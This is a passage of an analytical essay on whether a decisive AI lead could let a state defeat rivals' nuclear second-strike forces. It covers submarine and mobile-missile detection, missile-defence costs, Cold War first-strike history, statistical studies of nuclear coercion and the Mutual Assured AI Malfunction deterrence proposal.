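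Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. One reason is that no algorithm can recover information that noise has destroyed, and a defender can add noise and deception at every stage of the search. Another is that better sensors also help the defender, who can install and maintain them more easily close to home than an attacker can in a distant ocean. This home advantage matters most for Russia and China, because their submarines are easier to detect than American ones and mostly stay in defended waters near their own coasts, known as bastions. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open sea. American attack submarines are the best means of hunting Russian and Chinese missile submarines, and the United States had 50 of them in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

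Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion. After reviewing quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, Sanchez found that only using AI to process passive sonar data offered a real improvement. Sanchez considered even that gain evolutionary, and a threat to submarines in the coming decades "highly unlikely". This fairly directly contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites.

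Stefanick and Sanchez are more convincing on the physics, because making a sensor cheaper does not increase the depth at which it can detect a submarine. But Stefanick mostly considers tracking submarines through a long crisis or war. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because most boats are in port and the attacker has to find only a handful at sea, perhaps for less than an hour. Britain normally has just one at sea. Finding one boat briefly is much easier than following a whole fleet for months, so conclusions about long-term tracking do not fully apply to a surprise attack.

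Truck-borne missiles are easier to find. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. An AI system could be trained to search them using the many available pictures of these trucks, which China drives through Beijing in parades. The system would also narrow the area in which a truck might be, so fewer warheads would be needed to hit it. Pimpale considers this the part of a disarming strike most likely to succeed technically. It does not require much progress in AI, because radar satellites can already image moving objects of that size.

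But the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani lists nets over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites to open gaps in their coverage. None of these requires frontier AI. Pimpale estimates that a state could cover remote roads with mesh and fabric tunnels in weeks to months, which would hide trucks from radar and cameras. The attacker might then develop sensors that detect exhaust, and the defender might switch to sealed tunnels or electric trucks. By that point the defender would have spent a great deal and could no longer drive its trucks wherever it chose, but many of them would probably survive.

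None of this helps a state that leaves its trucks in their garrisons, as Russia and China usually do in peacetime. The defender's level of alert may therefore matter as much as the attacker's sensors. A state can quickly improve its chances by sending out more trucks and submarines, but this adds wear, causes more accidents and alarms its rivals.

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) argues that the technologies that could expose mobile forces could also help them hide, communicate and receive warning of an attack. Which effect is greater depends on who adopts the technologies first and how well.

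### Disabling command and communications

An attacker that cannot destroy all of an enemy's weapons might try to stop the order to fire from reaching the surviving ones. The American command system alone has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help an attacker track the mobile and airborne command posts. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, some of them 700 metres underground, because they are hard to destroy even once found.

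Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least sure about cyberattacks. An AI-assisted attack might disable early-warning systems or delay orders, and a delay could give the attacker time to find and destroy the remaining forces. But nuclear states guard these networks better than almost any others and run several in parallel, some on different software and some not digital. The attacker would probably need to get into the networks long beforehand to strike at the right moment, and if the defender noticed, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, so it would have to build a model from whatever its spies could learn.

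Pimpale also thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But Anthropic's Mythos model has discovered software vulnerabilities, and Pimpale argues an attacker could use such flaws to confuse the defender, delay its response or make it doubt a warning. Doubt about one kind of sensor could matter a lot because Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two kinds before authorising a launch.

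Disabling a nuclear force takes much more than skill at finding flaws in software the attacker can study. If a military network is isolated from the internet, the attacker first has to get in, and that skill does not solve this problem. The attacker would also have to disable several different networks within the same few minutes, which is harder than breaking into one. The defender can run equally capable models against its own real network, while the attacker has to practise on a guess at what that network looks like. This helps the defender only if it has such models and fixes the flaws they find.

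Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to fire. Russia built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, argues that an attack on command networks would realistically give the attacker minutes or hours. If so, the attacker would still need to find the submarines and have some way to deal with any it missed.

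### Intercepting the survivors

The United States has too few interceptors defending its territory to make up for a strike that misses one submarine carrying 80 warheads. It has 44 ground-based interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of stopping an incoming warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96% if they fail independently, but uses up the whole stock on 11 warheads. Firing one at each of 44 warheads would stop about 24 of the submarine's 80 and let about 56 through.

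Even a much better system that stopped each warhead with 99% probability would have only a 45% chance of stopping all 80 from that submarine. If only five warheads survived the attacker's first strike, its chance of stopping them all would be 95%. Missile defence is therefore most useful to an attacker that has already destroyed nearly all of its opponent's arsenal, which is why Pimpale judges it against a weakened second strike and considers defence against an intact arsenal implausible.

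Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more pessimistic. The defence has to detect a launch, track missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them, all in under 30 minutes. The missiles can release decoys that imitate warheads, and a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data on the rival's tests, and the rival could make those tests misleading. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as the long-range nuclear torpedo Russia is developing.

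An alternative is to put interceptors in orbit and hit missiles just after launch, before they can release their warheads and decoys. The United States studied this in the 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles and has revived it in its Golden Dome programme. But satellites keep moving, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to intercept a missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one of North Korea's Hwasong-18 missiles would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and that a modern missile with a faster launch would take many times more. Launching several missiles from the same place multiplies the number of interceptors needed, and a submarine can fire about one missile a minute.

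### Could AI reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

Pimpale's main argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles, and cannot keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender could cancel each missile the rival added for a tenth of its price.

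The example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, but a tenfold cut would only bring the two sides level. The longer essay estimates a larger reduction for interceptors, with the cost of the American ground-based interceptor potentially falling 23-fold, from $70 million to about $3 million.

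To support the forecast, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21–22%. AI could plausibly do much of this work. But even if it did all of it for free, 31–51% of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing and parts, and some of it might. For example, a star tracker, a sensor that measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand, because a small number of buyers have to pay for the design and testing.

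Pimpale does not expect AI to make missile silos much cheaper. Each American interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials. If the cost of an interceptor fell from $70 million to $3 million and the silo's cost stayed the same, their combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests housing interceptors in batteries to spread the cost, and putting many small kill vehicles (the part that hits the warhead) on each missile. On those assumptions, Pimpale thinks it highly likely that ground-based interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

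Pimpale estimates that an orbital layer of 100,000 interceptors might cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launch. The launch figure assumes that the price of reaching orbit falls from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100. At today's price, launch would cost $160 billion, which the United States could still afford over several years, since it spends over $800 billion a year on defence.

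The cost-exchange ratio is less favourable to the leader. In Pimpale's example, if stopping one missile takes 10,000 orbiting interceptors, stopping ten from the same place takes 100,000. At $200,000 for each interceptor in orbit, every extra missile in the salvo would cost the leader $2 billion, or $320 million using the lower figure of 1,600 interceptors per missile. Either way, the opposing state can add a missile for far less. A submarine may carry up to 20 missiles, so the 100,000-interceptor system, costing $20 billion, might stop only half of what one boat could fire, leaving the rest to ground-based interceptors.

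Decoys could undo the reversal for ground-based interceptors too. If a $1 million missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, the leader has to fire at ten objects, so even $100,000 interceptors would cost as much in total as the missile. If each interceptor has only a 55% chance of hitting, the leader needs several per object and again spends more than the attacker. Much therefore depends on whether AI can tell real warheads from decoys, which nobody outside the military programmes can judge with much confidence.

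Pimpale's strongest reply is that the leader could destroy most of the missiles on the ground, where accurate warheads may already be cheaper than the silos they destroy, instead of intercepting every missile in flight. The relevant cost ratio would then be the average over the whole campaign. This is a fair point, but the defence would then depend on a first strike that leaves very few surviving missiles, so the submarines become decisive again.

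### Building time and the defender's response

Once engineers have designed a cheap interceptor, it still has to be mass-produced. Pimpale treats this as the main technical uncertainty, because factories depend on practical knowledge that workers learn by doing and rarely write down. Engineers also have to run physical tests, which better AI does not speed up much. If a weapon takes six years to design and four to test and build, instant design would cut the total from ten years to four. Further improvements in AI would then save time only if they sped up testing and building. Pimpale allows three to five years to build the missile defences, and two to five years from a sufficient AI lead to the ability to strike.

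The rival would see much of this happening. Pimpale acknowledges that nobody can disguise large fields of interceptors or the launch of 100,000 satellites designed to attack missiles. An attacker could keep better intelligence analysis secret, because it runs on computers and uses data the attacker already collects. But if the attacker has only secret sensors, it can't intercept the weapons its strike misses. Building a shield as well would give the rival years of warning. This seems to me the greatest weakness in the case for a disarming strike.

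Pimpale does see a use for a visible build-up, because a rival that recognised it could not retaliate might give in without a war. If the leading state had better AI, it could also answer the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. But it would have to get through the years when its shield was obvious but not yet effective.

How well the defender could use those years depends on what it tried to do. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. The first of the new Columbia-class submarines formally began construction in 2020 and is due in 2031. Generous and colleagues argue that if AI greatly speeds up weapons research, an adversary could find ways around such systems faster than their owner could modify them. They propose preparing a wider variety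 of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats them all, although this could start an arms race.

Other measures are much quicker. Within months, a state can disperse its trucks, keep more submarines at sea, build decoys or adopt launch on warning. These steps do not guarantee retaliation, but they create doubt about whether a disarming strike would succeed, which may be enough to deter one. However, Winter-Levy warns that trucks driving faster will have more accidents, and that a government worried about its communications may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. A failed attempt to escape deterrence could therefore leave the nuclear balance much as it was but raise the risk of nuclear war.

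Defenders would have AI too, but some states would have far more than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States could probably not disarm China even after winning the race to advanced AI, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its forces and build new ones. Each improvement would give China time to make the next. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might gain little from the extra time its arsenal gave it. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons, fewer kinds of them and weaker economies. Pimpale also thinks that only the United States and China could attempt such a strike, and treats Russia only as a potential target.

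This ranking seems right for states acting alone, but Russia could buy or borrow Chinese AI. China would have a strong reason to provide it if an American strike on Russia would make China the next target. Winter-Levy's cheap countermeasures are also available to states with no AI industry. A large arsenal without good AI seems more likely to lose value over many years than to fail suddenly.

### A brief window

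All of this assumes that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, those states face a window of vulnerability until they adapt. Slow adaptation can open such a window even without a sudden leap in AI. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines before they grew quieter.

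If AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, such a window could be wide. The most dangerous version would probably involve intelligence analysis. The leading state might suddenly find that it could locate most of its rival's forces from data it already had. The rival would have no way of knowing this, so it would not put more submarines to sea.

Forces would still need time to integrate and test new technology, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without giving themselves away. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also mention the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, and that a defender could use AI to design better deceptions. Winter-Levy stops short of calling the problems intractable. That caution is sensible, since a superintelligence might find a method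 nobody has thought of, and there is no reliable way to estimate how likely that is.

A leader would still have to decide whether to trust the system. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, the leader would need to see about 300 trials in a row without a failure. The military could run those trials against its own submarines, which do not use the enemy's decoys or tactics. It could also follow the enemy's submarines for months, check each one the system found, and compare the number found with the number missing from port. It would have no such count for trucks that might be decoys or for weapons the enemy has kept secret, and it could not rehearse the strike itself.

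The leader would also have little time to resolve these doubts. Waiting for more evidence gives the rival a chance to move its forces, fix its communications or build its own AI, so the case for attacking is strongest when the system has the shortest record. An attack would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on the advice of a system that had never been used for this before. Winter-Levy observes that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, while life under a rival that has won the AI race is much harder to picture, which probably favours waiting. A leader who was convinced that the rival would soon have the same system, and would use it, might be more inclined to attack.

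## The record between nuclear rivals

Governments have considered attacking nuclear rivals several times, but none has tried to disarm one. A government may hold back because it cannot destroy the rival's forces, because it is unsure whether it can, because even a successful attack would have unacceptable consequences, or because its leaders think striking first is wrong. The reason matters because a large lead in AI might remove the first two obstacles but leave the other two.

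### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear-armed state from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Early in 1947 the country probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The official figures are lower, at 13, 50 and 170. The government released them only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

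The Soviet Union had no nuclear forces to disarm, so an attacker would have had to destroy its ability to wage war and to build a bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how American planners expected to fight. Under Pincher, a set of draft plans from 1946, bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The Harmon Report of 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. Early post-war studies concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun large parts of Western Europe.

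Some senior officials still wanted to strike first. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures would generally be the only effective defence, and that the United States must be ready to use them before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for the White House. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a largely nuclear preventive war in a classified memo in 1948. Francis Matthews, the Navy secretary, and General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued publicly for preventive war in 1950, and Anderson lost his post for it.

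By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, so the loudest advocates spoke up after the best opportunity had passed. The term "preventive war" also covers different proposals. Gentile uses it both for destroying a growing rival and for forestalling an attack that seems to be on its way, and the Bikini board's wording is closer to the second.

Gentile gives two reasons why preventive war never became policy. Nobody could settle what would justify it, and many Americans believed that their country should not strike first. President Harry Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." This is some of the best evidence of moral restraint in the record, but it comes from a memoir, and Gentile thinks Truman read later ideas about deterrence back into those years. The United States had hardly any bombs in 1946 and 1947, which is enough to explain its restraint then. By 1949,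 the prospect of a long war and the probable loss of Western Europe would have deterred even a leader with no scruples. Moral restraint was therefore never the only thing holding leaders back from an easy and certain victory.

The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States dominance over the Soviet Union either. While it lasted, Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

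### The Berlin crisis and the 1961 first-strike study

By 1960 the United States had about 18,600 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 1,600, few of which could reach American territory. In June 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty by December. The treaty would have ended the Western position in West Berlin. In July military and intelligence leaders briefed President Kennedy on plans for a first strike. The American Prospect (1994) reported that some of them apparently expected the United States to have enough missile superiority by late 1963 for a successful attack.

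The American war plan in 1961 would have launched up to 3,400 weapons and killed 54% of the Soviet population, by official estimates that counted only the first 72 hours. Planners expected at least 16 million American casualties. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Carl Kaysen (1961), an economist on the White House staff, doubted that a president would order such an attack if Soviet troops pushed back three divisions at the German border. He outlined a much smaller strike on the forces that could hit the United States, which he thought might be possible immediately.

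Kaysen counted 88 aim points, made up of 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields that bombers would use on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. The 26 airfields could be hit an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. In 21 cases one bomber could hit two neighbouring points, so 41 bombers would be enough. Allowing for the loss of a quarter on the way raised the number to 55. They would have to fly low to stay under Soviet radar and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other. Kaysen estimated that 500,000 to 1 million Soviet citizens would die, and saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success".

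According to the memo, the existing war plan also gave an average chance of 87% that at least one weapon would explode at a given aim point. At that rate, Kaysen's first wave would miss about eight of its 62 points, and its chance of hitting them all would be less than one in 5,000. A surprise raid might have done better than this average, and later waves could have returned to the points it missed. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that Soviet crews on routine standby needed up to three hours to launch their missiles. Crews on alert with fuelled missiles needed five to ten minutes.

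Kaysen acknowledged that if the plan failed, a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, and he assumed that a single Soviet missile carried seven megatons. The number of Soviet missile sites was uncertain, bombers might have dispersed, and submarines might have been at sea. The plan therefore relied on sparing Soviet cities and threatening them afterwards, in the hope that Moscow would not retaliate with its remaining weapons. Kaysen called the strength of Moscow's incentive to hold back "a matter of speculation".

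Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that Kennedy asked the military whether a limited first strike was feasible. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, advised striking first if war became inevitable and the key targets had been located. But he doubted the latest intelligence, which put the number of Soviet launch pads at about 20, and wanted to resume spy flights to look for more. Lemnitzer's reply in October defended the existing plan and in effect left Kennedy with no smaller option. Burr finds that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

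The United States could probably have destroyed most of the Soviet long-range force, so inability explains its restraint much less in this case than in 1947. The stronger reasons were uncertainty about what would survive and the number of Americans the surviving weapons could kill. Scruples about casualties could discourage an attack, but they could also make one more likely. Kaysen wanted a smaller attack partly because the existing plan was so horrifying, but a leader would find it easier to order a strike that killed a million people than one that killed half a country.

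Washington did publicly invoke its superiority. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said that American retaliation would make a Soviet attack "an act of self-destruction". Khrushchev had dropped the deadline four days earlier, so the speech does not explain why the crisis ended.

The opportunity did not last. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, calls the Soviet force of 1962 small and badly protected. By the end of the decade, it had roughly caught up with the American force in numbers and was much harder to destroy.

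### Following Soviet submarines

The American advantage lasted longer at sea. From the 1950s the US Navy laid lines of microphones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS. Its operators listened for the steady tones of a submarine's propellers and machinery, and in good conditions could pick them up across an ocean. They could give aircraft and submarines only an area to search, sometimes a very large one, and the contact often turned out to be a merchant ship or a whale.

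Soviet missile submarines of the late 1960s had to cross these barriers to get within missile range of the United States. American submarines met some on the way and followed them, occasionally for a whole patrol. The Soviet Union then built missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, which its submarines could fire from waters near home.

*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that American intelligence gained sources at the highest levels of the Soviet leadership in the late 1970s. These sources confirmed that the Soviet fleet would mainly defend its missile submarines in bastions, instead of attacking shipping in the Atlantic as most American admirals had expected. The US Navy's new strategy was to threaten the bastions in a crisis or early in a war. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal (1985) cites Admiral James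 Watkins, then head of the Navy, as expecting the submarines to shelter under the Arctic ice.

The Soviet Union also had an inside source, John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy. He began selling secrets in the late 1960s, including details of SOSUS, the Navy's submarine detection system. According to the Submarine Force Museum, Soviet planners restructured their naval war plans partly because of what Walker told them. Secrecy can prolong an advantage in finding submarines, but this secret leaked within a few years.

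Scholars still dispute how close the United States came to being able to sink the whole force. Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence tracked submarines and mobile missiles far better than most experts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but expects sceptics to object to how often the argument depends on words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence is still classified. Long says in a later article that American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War, and then only modestly.

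Even perfect tracking of its submarines would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had around 30,000 nuclear warheads by 1980 and kept many of its missiles in silos. The episode is therefore poor evidence of restraint, because a fully disarming strike was never possible. It is better evidence for keeping several kinds of nuclear force, since the Soviet land-based force became much harder to destroy in the same years that Soviet submarines were easiest to follow.

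Both superpowers kept competing in the 1970s, when each could already destroy the other. Brendan Green's book *The Revolution that Failed*, the subject of H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, asks why. Part of the answer is fear, which could be mistaken. Many Americans believed that new Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability", and the United States began a massive build-up largely in response. Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the window did not exist.

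Arms control was another way to compete. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the United States used the START talks of the 1980s to shift the nuclear balance in its favor, and the 1991 treaty reflected the American idea of stability rather than a compromise. If that is right, the United States gained more by negotiating with a weakening rival than by planning to disarm one.

### The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969

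China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and had perhaps 50 to 75 warheads by the end of the decade, while the Soviet Union had more than 10,000. In March 1969 Chinese troops nevertheless ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and more fighting followed. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. American officials had raised the same idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

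China's leaders took the danger seriously. Premier Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September and agreed to border talks. In October, the leaders feared a surprise attack when the Soviet negotiators arrived, so they scattered from Beijing and put their forces on alert. The talks opened, the fighting stopped, and China kept its weapons and most of its claims.

The Soviet Union could surely have wrecked the known test sites and factories, so a lack of means does little to explain why it didn't attack. It could not have been sure of destroying every bomb, and a few Chinese bombers and medium-range missiles could reach cities in Siberia and the Soviet Far East. The prospect of a long war was probably a stronger deterrent. The diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, while another senior officer, Nikolai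 Ogarkov, warned that a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and might begin an endless war. Moscow also had reason to think Washington would object. The available evidence shows little sign of moral restraint, but evidence on Soviet decision-making is thin, and the threats may have been a bluff from the start.

The crisis fits Wu's account of first-strike uncertainty, but it also shows the limits of nuclear superiority and of deterrence. The vast Soviet arsenal did not prevent the Chinese ambush, and China had to negotiate under threat that same year even though it had a small arsenal of its own.

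### Counting the cases

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a concession and threatened force to get it. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After adjusting for differences such as military power, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant advantage from having nuclear weapons.

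In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) found more evidence that large arsenals help states in crises. He divided 20 crises between nuclear states into pairs of opponents and counted each side of each pair as one observation, for a total of 52. The side with more warheads achieved its goals about 54% of the time, and the side with fewer about 15%. The link held in regressions that controlled for other factors, including conventional strength and how close the crisis was to each state's territory.

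These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann measured whether a state could extract a concession, usually from a country without nuclear weapons. Kroenig measured who came out ahead in a crisis between nuclear states, including defenders who gave nothing up. Nuclear superiority might help a state hold what it has without helping it take more. Sechser and Fuhrmann do not accept this reconciliation. They have argued that Kroenig's result depends on which crises count and on treating related pairs of states as separate evidence. For example, Britain and the United States faced the same opponent over Berlin, so the outcomes for the two are hardly independent.

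In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) examined whether pairs of nuclear states fight less. Earlier work on pairs of countries observed each year from 1885 to 2000 had implied that two nuclear states were millions of times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller traced this absurd estimate to the lack of any wars between nuclear states in the data, because the usual statistical methods break down when an outcome never occurs in one group. With methods suited to rare events, they found no significant difference in war or in smaller clashes. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict but not more war.

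A finding of "no significant difference" leaves open whether nuclear weapons have an effect. Suppose a typical pair of rivals has a 0.1% chance of war each year. Over 500 combined years of observing such pairs, the expected number of wars would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 61%. A record without wars would then be consistent with both nuclear weapons having no effect and nuclear weapons preventing every war. There have never been more than 36 pairs of nuclear states, and most have had little to fight about.

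The data also miss disputes that were settled quietly. A nuclear state might get its way in 60 of 100 disputes, with its rival giving in before anyone makes a threat in 50 of them. Only the other 50 would enter the data, and the state would win ten of those, a success rate of 20%. A researcher would conclude that nuclear weapons are nearly useless for coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this kind of selection and still found no nuclear advantage, but no test can fully account for disputes that left no record. Kroenig's sample has a similar problem, because a government that expects to lose a nuclear crisis has good reason to avoid one.

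These studies also don't measure the ability to disarm a rival. Kroenig defines the superior side simply as the one with more warheads. For most of the period, the United States usually had the larger arsenal in these crises, so the effect of having more warheads is hard to separate from that of its other sources of power. The statistics provide evidence about coercion under mutual vulnerability, but hardly any about what a state would do if that vulnerability ended.

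### States that gave up nuclear weapons

Four states have given up nuclear weapons that they had built or inherited, and none did so after a disarming strike. These states differed mainly in whether they could have used the weapons.

| State | Weapons | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6 bombs | Complete | Dismantled them itself around 1990 |
| Ukraine | About 1,800 strategic warheads | Held them, but Moscow controlled launch | Sent the last to Russia in 1996 |
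| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 strategic warheads | Moscow controlled launch | Sent the last to Russia in 1995 |
| Belarus | About 80 strategic warheads | Moscow controlled launch | Sent the last to Russia in 1996 |

South Africa is the only state that has given up a working nuclear arsenal under its full control. It had no nuclear rival, the Soviet-backed forces it feared in Angola were leaving, and its government wanted to end the country's isolation as apartheid collapsed. Its bombs had to be delivered by aircraft and could not have survived an attack by a major power. The government chose freely to disarm, but by then the weapons had lost most of their purpose.

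Ukraine's position was less clear because its government had physical custody of the weapons but not the codes to fire them. Many of the officers guarding them were loyal to Ukraine, and its factories had built some of the missiles. Specialists disagree about how long Ukraine would have needed to install its own controls, and only Russia was equipped to provide some of the maintenance the warheads would have needed. *The Third Nuclear Age* (Rose, 2026) says that Kyiv agreed to hand over the weapons under foreign pressure it had little ability to resist. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan security assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum.

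The political scientist John Mearsheimer objected in 1993 that no state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee and that only nuclear weapons would reliably deter Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, which illustrates the commitment problem. Ukraine had no working deterrent to trade away. It gave up the chance to build one, and building it might have caused a crisis with both Moscow and Washington.

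No government with a second-strike capability of its own has given it up under pressure. The next one pressed to do so will know that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and was later invaded by Russia.

### How nuclear states are responding now

States that fear for their deterrent are expanding their arsenals. In 2013, Kristensen and Norris estimated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that China had about 250 warheads and might approach France's 300 by the end of the decade. They warned that better American missile defences could push China to put several warheads on each missile. China now has about 620 warheads. In July 2026 it fired a missile into the Pacific, its second such test in two years after more than four decades without one.

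The United States announced Golden Dome in January 2025. Perry World House also reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that he wanted limited nuclear options that a president could rationally use. Americans may regard Golden Dome's interceptors and usable nuclear options as protection against Russia and China, but to a planner in Beijing they are also what a state would want before a first strike.

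France cut its stockpile from about 540 warheads in 1992 to around 300 two decades later. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase, together with a policy of "forward deterrence" meant to help protect other European states. The increase responds to Europe's declining confidence in American protection, which Rose thinks allies can no longer fully trust. France's own submarines are no easier to find than before.

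When New START expired in February 2026, Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up were two obstacles to a successor. The concern about China will be hard to negotiate away, because three states cannot each have an arsenal as large as the other two combined. If the United States builds enough to match Russia and China together, each of them faces a force larger than its own. All three could still have enough to retaliate, but only if none of them comes to believe that a rival's sensors and interceptors can find or stop most of its own weapons.

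## Strategic models of a large AI lead

A nuclear deterrent protects a state from an opponent with far better AI only if the opponent has to attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguished two positions that such an opponent might reach. A state with a strategic monopoly could overcome all its rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons. A state with subnuclear dominance could win almost any contest short of nuclear war, but its rivals' nuclear missiles would still work.

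*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who expect a strategic monopoly usually reason. They expect that once AI can do most AI research, a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader would then use its AI to invent and mass-produce new weapons and defences, and finally disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Any of these steps could fail.

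Subnuclear dominance is much easier to achieve. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk a nuclear war over it. They argue that a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might win such proxy wars with impunity. If China won the race to AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

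Enough losses of this kind could disempower a state whose missiles still work. Suppose the state has ten allies, values each at 10 units, and would suffer 1,000 units of damage in a nuclear war. By the earlier formula for resolve (the stake divided by the stake plus the damage), it should accept up to about a 9% risk of nuclear war to keep all ten. If a rival takes them one at a time, the state should accept only about a 1% risk to keep each one. It may therefore lose every ally without any single loss justifying a nuclear threat.

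Goldstein and Salib conclude that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. If deterrence holds, the winner will not rule the world. But if deterrence seems likely to fail, states will take dangerous steps to save it. They might let more people order a launch, or build automatic retaliation systems like Russia's Perimeter. A desperate state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own soil, causing a nuclear winter. No missile defence could stop that, though the threat would be hard to believe because the state would be killing its own people.

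### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that expects to lose its deterrent may act while it still has one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and that expecting sabotage would discourage anyone from making such a bid. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance.

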